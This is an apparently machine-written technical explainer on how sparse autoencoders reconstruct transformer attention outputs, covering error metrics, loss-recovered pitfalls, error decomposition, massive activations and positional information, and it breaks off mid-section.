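# What sparse reconstructions of attention outputs miss

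## Attention outputs, sparse dictionaries and three ways to miss something

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a name, a topic or a grammatical role. Most early work applied SAEs to other parts of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. By 2024 researchers were also training them on attention layers, the only layers that carry information from one word to another. In *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) list detecting hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous agents among the uses they hope for. But the rebuilt vector never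 matches the original exactly, and part of what an attention layer computes is not in its output.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Each layer is either a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately, or an attention layer, which moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has twelve heads per layer.

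Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". A small set of attention heads copies the name, but one head is easier to follow.

At the second "Aunt", the head multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the vector at every position so far, including the current one, by a second matrix $W_K$ to get a key for each position. The attention score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, usually divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern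 at the second "Aunt". With invented numbers, if "Sally" scores 4 and the other thirteen tokens score 0, "Sally" gets a weight of about 0.81 and each of the others about 0.015. Adding the same amount to all fourteen scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

To move information between positions, the head uses a third matrix, $W_V$, to turn the vector at each position into a value vector. It then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In this example the result, written $z$, is mostly the value vector of "Sally", with small contributions from the other positions. Because $z$ is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps it back to the full width of the residual stream. The layer then adds up the contributions of all its heads.

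Put together, with $x_s$ for the residual stream at source position $s$ and $h$ for the head, the attention output at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_{h}\sum_{s\le t}A^{h}_{t,s}\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,x_s,\qquad A^{h}_{t,s}=\frac{\exp\left(q^h_t\cdot k^h_s/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\left(q^h_t\cdot k^h_r/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}.$$

Here $q^h_t=W_Q^h x_t$ is the query, $k^h_s=W_K^h x_s$ is the key and $d_h$ is the head's dimension. The formula leaves out biases and the normalisation of the layer's input. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, which changes the scores without directly modifying the residual stream.

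*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits this formula into two computations, and most later work on attention assumes this split. The QK computation determines where a head attends, and it uses the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which enter the formula only through the weights $A$. The OV computation uses the product $W_O W_V$ and determines what the head moves from a position once it attends there. The two are separate enough that a researcher can run a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with the patterns held at their recorded values. In the paper's attention-only models, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

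The split limits what very small models can do. In a model with a single attention layer, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The words "in" and "at" affect only how strongly the head attends back to "keep". The words it then makes more likely depend on "keep" alone, so it raises "mind" and "bay" together. In such models, the OV side most often copies tokens. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying, according to a summary statistic that Elhage and colleagues consider good but not conclusive evidence.

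### The dictionary

It would be convenient if each head had one job, because then a list of heads would serve as a dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, went through all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. Their alternative unit is the SAE latent. They place the $z$ vectors of all heads in a layer end to end, train one SAE on the joined vector, and write

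$$z=\hat z+\varepsilon(z)=\sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon(z).$$

Each $d_i$ is a unit-length direction in the dictionary. The coefficient $f_i(z)\ge 0$ is the activation of latent $i$ on this token, and it is zero for most latents. The bias vector $b$ is the same for every token. The reconstruction $\hat z$ is the sum of all the terms except the error $\varepsilon(z)$, so $\varepsilon(z) = z - \hat z$.

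An encoder computes the activations by multiplying $z$ by a matrix, adding a bias and applying a nonlinear function that sets most of the results to zero. SAEs differ in how they enforce these zeros. Early SAEs add a penalty on the sum of all activations (an L1 penalty) to the squared reconstruction error. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs set to zero every activation below a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

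*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" for a direction that an SAE learns and "feature" for a concept that the language model is supposed to represent. Other authors use "feature" for both. The distinction matters here because an SAE misses a feature when none of its latents match it.

### Before or after the output matrix

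Kissane and colleagues could have trained on the layer's final output, $W_O z$. They chose $z$ because of a property of the joined vector: it has a separate stretch of coordinates for each head, so every dictionary direction falls into slices, one per head. The length of a slice is a rough measure of how much that head contributes to writing the latent. The score of latent $i$ for head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the summed lengths of all the slices,

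$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

In a layer of twelve heads, a latent that draws evenly on all of them scores about 0.08 for each head, while a latent that draws on only one scores 1 for that head. Training on all the heads at once also finds features that several heads write together, which a separate SAE for each head would split.

A second method works on a particular text instead of on the weights. Before the nonlinear step, a latent's activation is a linear function of $z$, and $z$ is a weighted sum of value vectors. With the attention pattern held fixed, the activation therefore splits into one contribution from each head and source position. For a latent that fires on the second "Aunt", this would show that most of its activation came from the token "Sally". The method also works on the final output, which is also a sum over heads and positions,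 but there a researcher can't read the heads directly from the dictionary's slices.

Kissane and colleagues expected SAEs trained on $z$ and on the attention output to learn the same features, because the output is a linear transformation of $z$, so a direction $d$ in $z$ becomes $W_O d$ in the output. However, training minimises squared error, and an error $\varepsilon$ in $z$ reaches the later layers as $W_O\varepsilon$. If $W_O$ shrinks some directions almost to nothing, an SAE on $z$ uses latents on detail that the rest of the model hardly receives. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that $W_O$ does compress $z$ in this way. Attention outputs have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions that the activations use) of about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and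 the pattern holds across GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The two sites are therefore not interchangeable in practice. In the Gemma models a normalisation step also follows $W_O$, so even the linear relation is only approximate there.

Public collections differ on this point. Both Gemma Scope releases follow Kissane and colleagues and use $z$. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the final output of each attention layer in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

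| Work | Models with attention SAEs | Site | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (every layer); one layer each of Gemma-2B and GELU-2L | $z$ | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | $z$ | JumpReLU |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | $z$ | JumpReLU |
| He and colleagues (Llama) | Llama-3.1-8B | final output | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training |
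| He and colleagues (Qwen) | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | final output | JumpReLU |

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses another design, with sparse features for both the inputs and the outputs of individual heads.

### Absent, in the error, or unreadable

Suppose researchers train an SAE on the layer that copies "Sally". In the best case, they find one latent that fires on the second "Aunt" and raises the probability of "Sally". Kissane and colleagues found a similar latent for "board" in GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. In a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black", it fires on the second "black". They found hundreds more that predict a token will come next because it did last time. When the SAE has no such latent, the information can go missing in three places, each with a different remedy.

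The missing information may be absent from the attention output. The vector that the head writes at the second "Aunt" consists mostly of material from "Sally". The head could write the same vector whether it picked out "Sally" because it is a name, because it is an aunt's name, or because it came right after the earlier "Aunt". Different attention patterns can even produce identical outputs. An SAE with no error would show that the head copied "Sally" but not why, because the reasons lie in the queries and keys. A larger dictionary on the attention output would not help. Kamath and colleagues had to examine the queries and keys, using SAEs on the residual stream instead of the attention output. They concluded that the copying heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

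The information can also be in the attention output but missing from the SAE's reconstruction. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for "first name of a relative" but none for "Sally". The reconstruction then shows that the name belongs to a relative, but the difference between Sally and Mary stays in the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon$. If researchers replace the original vector with the reconstruction while the model runs, the model may well predict a common name for an aunt. If they add $\varepsilon$ back, the model predicts "Sally" again. This kind of loss is the easiest to detect because researchers can compute $\varepsilon$ directly, although they can't interpret it. A better dictionary might recover the missing information.

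Finally, the SAE can reconstruct the vector well and still explain nothing. The active latents might add up to "Sally" while one of them fires on names and chapter headings, another on words that begin with S, and a third with no discernible pattern. The model's predictions change little when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, so every numerical measure of error is low, and the problem shows only when someone inspects the latents. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random latents in each SAE and could interpret 60% to 97% of them across the layers of GPT-2 Small, and 66% in the one layer of Gemma-2B. They caution that the samples are small and human judgement is fallible. A latent that looks interpretable from the examples that activate it most strongly may still represent only part of a feature.

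Two known effects in SAEs push information towards this unreadable state. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into many narrower latents. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of the activity of a broader one, so a latent for first names might not activate on "Sally" because a "Sally" latent covers it. In the Qwen3 work, He and colleagues suggest both as a possible reason why their attention SAEs with 65,000 latents recovered the performance of Qwen3-1.7B less stably than those with 16,000. Their explanation remains a conjecture, because they measured the model's loss, and a higher loss points primarily to the error term.

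### What explanations inherit

These omissions matter mainly because researchers use latents to explain behaviour as well as to catalogue them. *Circuit Tracing* describes a widely used procedure that replaces parts of the network (there, the MLP layers) with sparse substitutes, runs this "replacement model" on a prompt, and draws a graph of which features influenced which. The graph can include only features that the substitutes contain. Information in the error term appears as an unlabelled node, and information that was never at the reconstructed site does not appear.

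The earlier graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which held attention patterns fixed, had a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". The edge is correct, but Kamath and colleagues call it "not a useful explanation" because it doesn't show why the model attended to that token rather than another. They write that for many prompts this gap makes the graphs useless. In a different example, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War. By breaking the attention scores down into features, Kamath and colleagues traced the choice to "correct answer" features on that option. They could not find out how the model had computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

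*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* calls the reason each head attends where it does "a crucial part of finding circuits". Its method, ACC++, looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another, using a single run of the original model rather than a substitute.

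## How large the error is and what it consists of

Researchers measure the error term $\varepsilon$ either by comparing its size with that of the activation or by splicing the reconstruction into the model and recording how much worse the predictions become. Loss recovered, the figure papers quote most often from splicing, depends on the SAE's position in the model as well as its quality.

### The measures, and a percentage that misleads

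Write $x$ for the activation at whatever site the SAE covers and $\hat x$ for its reconstruction. The normalised mean squared error is

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where the averages run over tokens and $\bar x$ is the mean activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that outputs the mean on every token. Many papers call it the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and quote one minus it as "explained variance".

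Llama Scope divides by $\lVert x\rVert^2$ without subtracting the mean, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores from the formula above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean activation has a squared length of 9 and that tokens vary around it with a variance of 1. An SAE that outputs the mean on every token would score 90% by the Llama Scope formula and 0% by the formula above. Scores for $z$ and for the final attention output are not directly comparable either, because $W_O$ compresses $z$.

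An error figure means little without the sparsity that goes with it, since an SAE can usually reduce its error by using more latents. The standard measure is

$$L_0=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\{\,i : f_i(x)>0\,\}\bigr|,$$

the average number of latents active per token.

For splicing, researchers use the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Let $\ell$ be the loss of the untouched model, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activation, which amounts to deleting it. Then

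$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{\ell_{\text{SAE}}-\ell}{\ell_{\text{zero}}-\ell}.$$

The numerator is the increase in loss from replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, often called delta loss or splice cost, and the denominator does not depend on the SAE.

In an invented example, deleting an attention layer raises the loss by 0.10 nats and replacing its output with an SAE reconstruction raises it by 0.02, so the SAE recovers 80% of the loss. Deleting the residual stream at the same depth raises the loss by 8 nats and replacing it with an SAE reconstruction raises it by 0.16, so that SAE recovers 98%. The residual-stream SAE has the higher percentage but adds eight times as much loss. It lowers the probability the model gives the right token by about 15% (as a geometric average), compared with about 2% for the attention SAE. The percentages recovered are relative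 to the loss from deletion, which is much larger for the residual stream because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far, while an attention layer adds one increment to it.

Kissane and colleagues warn of this in an appendix and advise others to record the raw losses as well. They also concede that zeros may be too harsh a baseline. Replacing the activation with its mean instead usually increases the loss less and therefore gives lower percentages. If mean replacement increased the loss by 0.05 nats in the invented attention layer, the same SAE would recover 60% instead of 80%.

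### The 2024 figures for GPT-2 Small

The attention SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained for GPT-2 Small are still a common reference point, although newer training methods have overtaken them. These are their results for the concatenated head output $z$ of each layer:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
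| Loss recovered | 99% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 83% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 89% |

On the second layer of the research model GELU-2L, an SAE recovered 87% with 12 active latents per token. On layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a much larger model, an SAE needed 90 active latents per token and recovered 75%.

They aimed for an L0 of about 20 and about 80% recovery, because an influential earlier SAE on MLP activations had recovered 79%. They say that with their limited compute they were probably far from the best available trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 had 49,152 latents, twice as many as the others, and recovered 85% and 83%. Both figures are well inside the range of the narrower dictionaries, but layers differ too much for this comparison to show the effect of width.

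The 99% at layer 0 is hard to interpret. The heads there read only token and position embeddings, so their output may be easy to reconstruct from three latents. Or deleting the layer may raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. The raw losses would distinguish these explanations, which the percentage alone can't do.

### One layer, three sites

A fair comparison needs SAEs for the attention, MLP and residual-stream sites of one layer, with similar L0 and the raw losses reported. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) provides these for several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A gated SAE determines which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate, and its sparsity penalty applies only to the first step. The attention SAEs are again on $z$. The rows below are the gated SAEs with the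 closest L0 at layer 20, and the figures in nats are differences between the reported losses.

| Model, layer 20 | Site | L0 | Cost of deleting (nats) | Cost of splicing (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Attention ($z$) | 36.5 | 0.057 | 0.0032 | 94.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | MLP output | 30.9 | 0.132 | 0.0090 | 93.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Residual stream | 38.7 | 8.49 | 0.417 | 95.1% |
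| Gemma-7B | Attention ($z$) | 22.8 | 0.030 | 0.0035 | 88.2% |
| Gemma-7B | MLP output | 24.4 | 0.146 | 0.0177 | 87.8% |
| Gemma-7B | Residual stream | 28.0 | 17.05 | 0.251 | 98.5% |

In Pythia the three percentages are almost the same, yet the residual-stream SAE raises the loss 130 times as much as the attention SAE. Part of that gap may come from width, since the residual-stream dictionary there has 32,768 latents and the other two have 131,072. But the gap is still about seventyfold in Gemma, where all three dictionaries have 131,072 latents. The residual-stream baseline is also oddly easy to beat. Deleting the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma gives a loss of 19.6 nats, while guessing uniformly among its roughly 256,000 tokens would give about 12.5.

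The percentage of loss recovered can also mislead when comparing attention layers within one model. In Pythia-2.8B, the gated SAEs for layers 12 and 28 have nearly the same L0 (27.1 and 27.8) and loss recovered (73.1% and 73.4%). Using the layer 12 reconstruction raises the loss by 0.0116 nats, while using the layer 28 reconstruction raises it by 0.0017, because the model barely uses the attention output of layer 28. Deleting that output raises the loss by only 0.0062 nats.

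Lieberum and colleagues report the same ordering of sites for Gemma 2, where delta loss is consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP and attention SAEs. A low delta loss at one attention layer is therefore expected, and is weak evidence that the SAE has captured what the layer does. Wang and colleagues rebuilt activations in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B from their largest singular components, without using an SAE. For the attention output, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of the loss, against 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. An attention SAE could therefore leave out more than half of the dimensions and still recover nearly all of the loss.

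Some of the error in older attention SAEs comes from the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each activation and so trains the SAE to make activations too small. If a single latent should have the value 1 and the penalty has weight 1, the SAE minimises $(1-f)^2+f$, which gives $f=\tfrac12$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure this shrinkage by the average scale of the reconstructions, where 1 means no bias. At attention layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the scale was between 0.72 and 0.90 for ordinary L1 SAEs and between 0.99 and 1.04 for gated ones. Removing the bias helps. At an L0 of about 25, the ordinary SAE recovered 83.0%, and a gated SAE recovered 88.2% with slightly fewer active latents and a smaller dictionary. Kissane and colleagues also trained with an L1 penalty, so their errors probably include some shrinkage.

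Loss recovered can exceed 100%, the score of a perfect reconstruction. At attention layer 27 of Gemma-7B, an SAE with an L0 of 0.0 scored 121%. It had practically no active latents, so it output the same vector on nearly every token, and the model's loss fell from 2.54 to 2.43 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their text, which differed from the data Google had used to train Gemma. On that text the model did better with the layer's output held at its mean.

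Comparing the spliced model's predictions with the original model's, instead of with the text, avoids this. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$, where $p$ and $\hat p$ are the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to each possible next token $y$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a change in the predictions that improves the loss still counts as an error.

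KL divergence and reconstruction error can also rank the same substitutes differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared two sparse substitutes for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B. One was a learned dictionary, and the other kept only the most active of the layer's own neurons and passed the result through a trained linear map. The neuron version had lower KL divergence but much higher FVU. Adding further trained terms to it lowered its FVU without changing its KL divergence. They tested only MLP layers, but squared error need not track what the model uses at an attention site either. The result for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that much of an attention output matters little downstream.

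### What a matrix can predict

The error could be featureless noise, which no dictionary could remove, or it could consist of features for which the dictionary has no latent, which a better dictionary might find. The error's size and its effect on the model don't show what it consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with a linear regression.

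Take again the dictionary with no latent for "Sally". What it misses lies along one direction, and a fixed matrix can read that part off the activation. An error that the SAE itself introduces, say because a latent with a threshold fires when it should not, is a nonlinear function of the activation, and a matrix will mostly fail to predict it. So Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix $B$ and the constant $c$ that best predict the error from the activation,

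$$\varepsilon(x)\approx Bx+c,$$

and called the prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

They used existing Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. For most SAEs, a linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. Shrinkage can't account for the matrix's predictions. A matrix that only scaled reconstructions back up would give predictions parallel to the activation, but the cosine similarity between the predictions and the activation was only about 0.5.

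Engels and colleagues then tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. They took a 16,000-latent SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left about 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and about 59% for the nonlinear error. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each new latent from examples and then use it to predict where the latent fires. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. Because the new SAE left more than half of the linear error's variance unexplained, the experiment doesn't show that the linear error is a collection of missing features.

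Adding either part back to the reconstruction during a forward pass reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out the nonlinear part hurts the model's predictions.

The interpretation assumes that activations are a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder. If so, linear error is mostly the dense remainder and features that the SAE has not learned, and nonlinear error is mostly what the SAE introduces. To check this, Engels and colleagues fed an SAE its own reconstructions, for which they knew the true features, and added measured amounts of noise. The estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and the estimate of the introduced part correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The same check failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead. The method therefore seems to need data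 with the structure that real dictionaries have, which makes an SAE's own reconstructions a favorable test case.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error hardly changed as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, which fits the constant floor that others have found in scaling laws. Engels and colleagues also kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5%, but almost all of the reduction was in the linear error.

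Engels and colleagues split only the errors of residual-stream SAEs. They used attention SAEs only as predictors, in one test. The residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream before it and the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP, so they tested how well reconstructions of those components predict the error of the SAE on the sum. The reconstructions explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. These results don't show how the error of an attention SAE splits into linear and nonlinear parts. Attention outputs have low effective rank, which is one reason to expect a different split. Testing this would require only running the regressions, since Gemma Scope and Llama Scope already include attention SAEs.

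### Tokens outside the average

All of these figures are averages over tokens, and the choice of which tokens to count can change them by more than any improvement in the SAE.

A few tokens, often the first in a text, produce residual-stream vectors with enormous values in a handful of coordinates. Researchers call these massive activations. They are connected to attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever they mean. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of ten models and found that in many of them almost all of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU splits into

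$$\text{FVU}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where the last term is the error in all the other directions. The SAEs rebuild the dominant direction nearly perfectly, so the reported figure is the content error multiplied by $1-w_1$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The headline figure understated that error by a factor of about 890.

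The size of the effect in published dictionaries depends on how their makers treated the outliers. The median ratio of content error to total error was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and between 1.02 and 1.05 in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2. OpenAI normalises each activation before encoding it, and when Delisle and Tan scored one of the GPT-2 dictionaries on the original activations, its ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, the median ratio was 98.8. Its makers had removed extremely long activations before training but did not state their cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations in the early and middle layers they tested and lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

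Fewer than one token in a hundred can therefore determine whether a dictionary appears to explain nearly everything. Leaving such tokens out gives a more accurate figure for ordinary text, but that figure doesn't cover the excluded tokens, which the model does use. Splicing in a dictionary of this kind also requires choosing what to put at the excluded positions, and keeping the original activations there makes the splice look less damaging than a full replacement would be. Delisle and Tan instead subtract the dominant direction before training, pass it around the SAE and add it back afterwards. At the same number of active latents, this lowered the content error in every model they compared, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

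Their own SAEs are all on the residual stream, so their results don't show how large the effect is for attention SAEs. The arithmetic applies to any site where one direction dominates, though, so attention SAEs are worth checking too. Wang and colleagues guard against a related problem in their rank estimates by excluding activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean, both for attention outputs and for the other sites. They describe such activations as extremely rare.

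Dropping the first position, another common remedy, works only in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cuts the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% afterward, because the outliers also occur elsewhere in the text.

Engels and colleagues drop the first 200 positions of every 1,024-token text because Lieberum and colleagues had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Including those tokens lowers the average error, especially in shorter texts. Kissane and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so the 200-token filter would remove all of their training activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens for Gemma-7B and 2,048 for Pythia-2.8B. The percentages in these papers are based on different text lengths, as well as different models and methods.

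Even an average over every token can hide a serious failure on a few of them. Suppose that one token in 200 is a name that attention copies from earlier in the text, and that splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by 3 nats on those tokens only. The average loss rises by 0.015 nats, which is less than the increase from the MLP SAE for Gemma-7B in the table above. But the probability the model gives the correct name falls to a twentieth of what it was.

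Real errors are uneven in a similar way. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large residual-stream SAE's error on a token quite well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on that token by a constant. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. Printing the loss by token type, or listing the tokens with the highest loss, would show which tokens these are.

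## Position

An average error can also hide how an SAE's accuracy changes along a text. Positional information covers a token's absolute position, its distance from another token, and its place relative to a marker, and an attention output can carry some of these more easily than others. In the prompt about Aunt Sally, "Sally" is the sixth token, stands eight tokens before the second "Aunt", and comes directly after the first "Aunt", which serves as a marker. Sentence boundaries and words such as "and" can also be markers.

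### What a head can pass on

GPT-2 Small uses learned absolute embeddings. It has one trained vector $p_s$ for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own vector $e_s$ before the first layer. Leaving out normalisation, the first attention layer therefore writes

$$o_t=\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,e_s+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,p_s.$$

The second sum combines position vectors from the positions the heads attended to. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "Sally" can copy the vector for position six along with the name, provided its matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ preserve it. The output can then contain the absolute position of the source. It doesn't contain the distance, but a later layer that receives the vectors for positions six and fourteen could compute it.

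Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models use rotary embeddings and add no position vector. They rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, taking the coordinates in pairs and rotating each pair at its own speed. If $R_s$ is the rotation for position $s$, the score before scaling is

$$(R_t q_t)\cdot(R_s k_s)=q_t\cdot R_{s-t}\,k_s,$$

so it depends on the content of the two positions and the distance between them. For example, let the query and the key both be $(1,0)$, with a rotation of 0.1 radians per position. The score is then about 0.995 at a distance of one token and 0.70 at a distance of eight. The model does not rotate the value vectors. Distance changes how much of each value vector goes into the output, and nothing in the sum records it.

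Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores by features in the residual stream, and note that the rotation complicates this method. If a text mentions several names with titles, a copying head should presumably attend to the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues leave the role of position in that choice to future work.

Attention outputs do carry some distances as content. On the token "Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "last token was Aunt". A small set of heads helps produce them by attending one token back. These features record a distance of exactly one, and heads can write them under either kind of embedding.

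Positions relative to a marker are easier still, because heads can attend to the marker token. In GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues found a latent that fires inside questions beginning with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. At least three heads contribute to it. Earlier "Which" tokens account for more than half of the variance in its activation, and for over 95% when the activation is strong. The latent indicates that a token is part of the question, but not how far it is from "Which".

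### Absolute position in rotary models

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that rotary models can readily tell the fiftieth token of a text from the hundredth without relying on the surrounding tokens. This is unexpected because rotary scores depend only on content and distance.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single head can write absolute position into its output even in a model with no positional encoding. The construction needs every text to begin with the same start token. The head has the same key everywhere, so at position $t$ it gives each of the $t$ tokens so far a weight of $1/t$. Its value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The output is $1/t$, and later layers can read the position from it.

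Trained models without positional encodings also acquire this information. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained small networks to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from its vector after each layer. The predictions were no better than chance in the first layer, but by the middle layer they were about as good as those for a model with learned positional embeddings. All the models lost much of the information in their final layers.

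*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that position can be read even from a randomly initialised model given random input vectors, and that accuracy improves with more layers. An average of $t$ independent random vectors has $1/t$ the variance of a single vector, so the spread of an attention output shrinks as the text gets longer.

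These probes read the residual stream rather than attention outputs. But an MLP layer applies the same function at every position, so in a model without position vectors, any difference between positions must first arise in an attention output. Attention outputs are therefore the right place to look for it with an SAE.

A signal like $1/t$ would be hard for such an SAE to preserve, though. It falls by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only about 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001, so a small reconstruction error would erase the difference between late positions. The signal is also present on every token, so a sparse dictionary must either represent it with latents that fire almost all the time or leave its variation in the reconstruction error.

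The 2026 paper on rotary models traces the position-dependent part of the residual stream to the first token. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on the token there. The attention sink is a less likely source, because it follows a token rather than a position. When the start token moves from position 0 to position 8, the sink moves with it, and replacing the start token with a random uncommon one suppresses the sink.

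The sink still matters for SAEs, because heads that read from it pass on the identity of the token there. In models that always insert a start token, this signal is the same for every text, so an SAE's bias could represent most of it. In Qwen models the signal varies with the first token of the text, so one bias vector can't represent it. Lieberum and colleagues exclude activations at the start token from training, but this doesn't remove the information that other tokens have read from it.

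### Position latents before any attention

The clearest evidence of how SAEs handle position comes from the residual stream at the input to GPT-2 Small, before any attention. The activation there is just $e_s+p_s$, so researchers could run an SAE on every combination of token and position instead of relying on a sample of text. The SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on texts 128 tokens long. To find latents that respond to position, they averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as its score.

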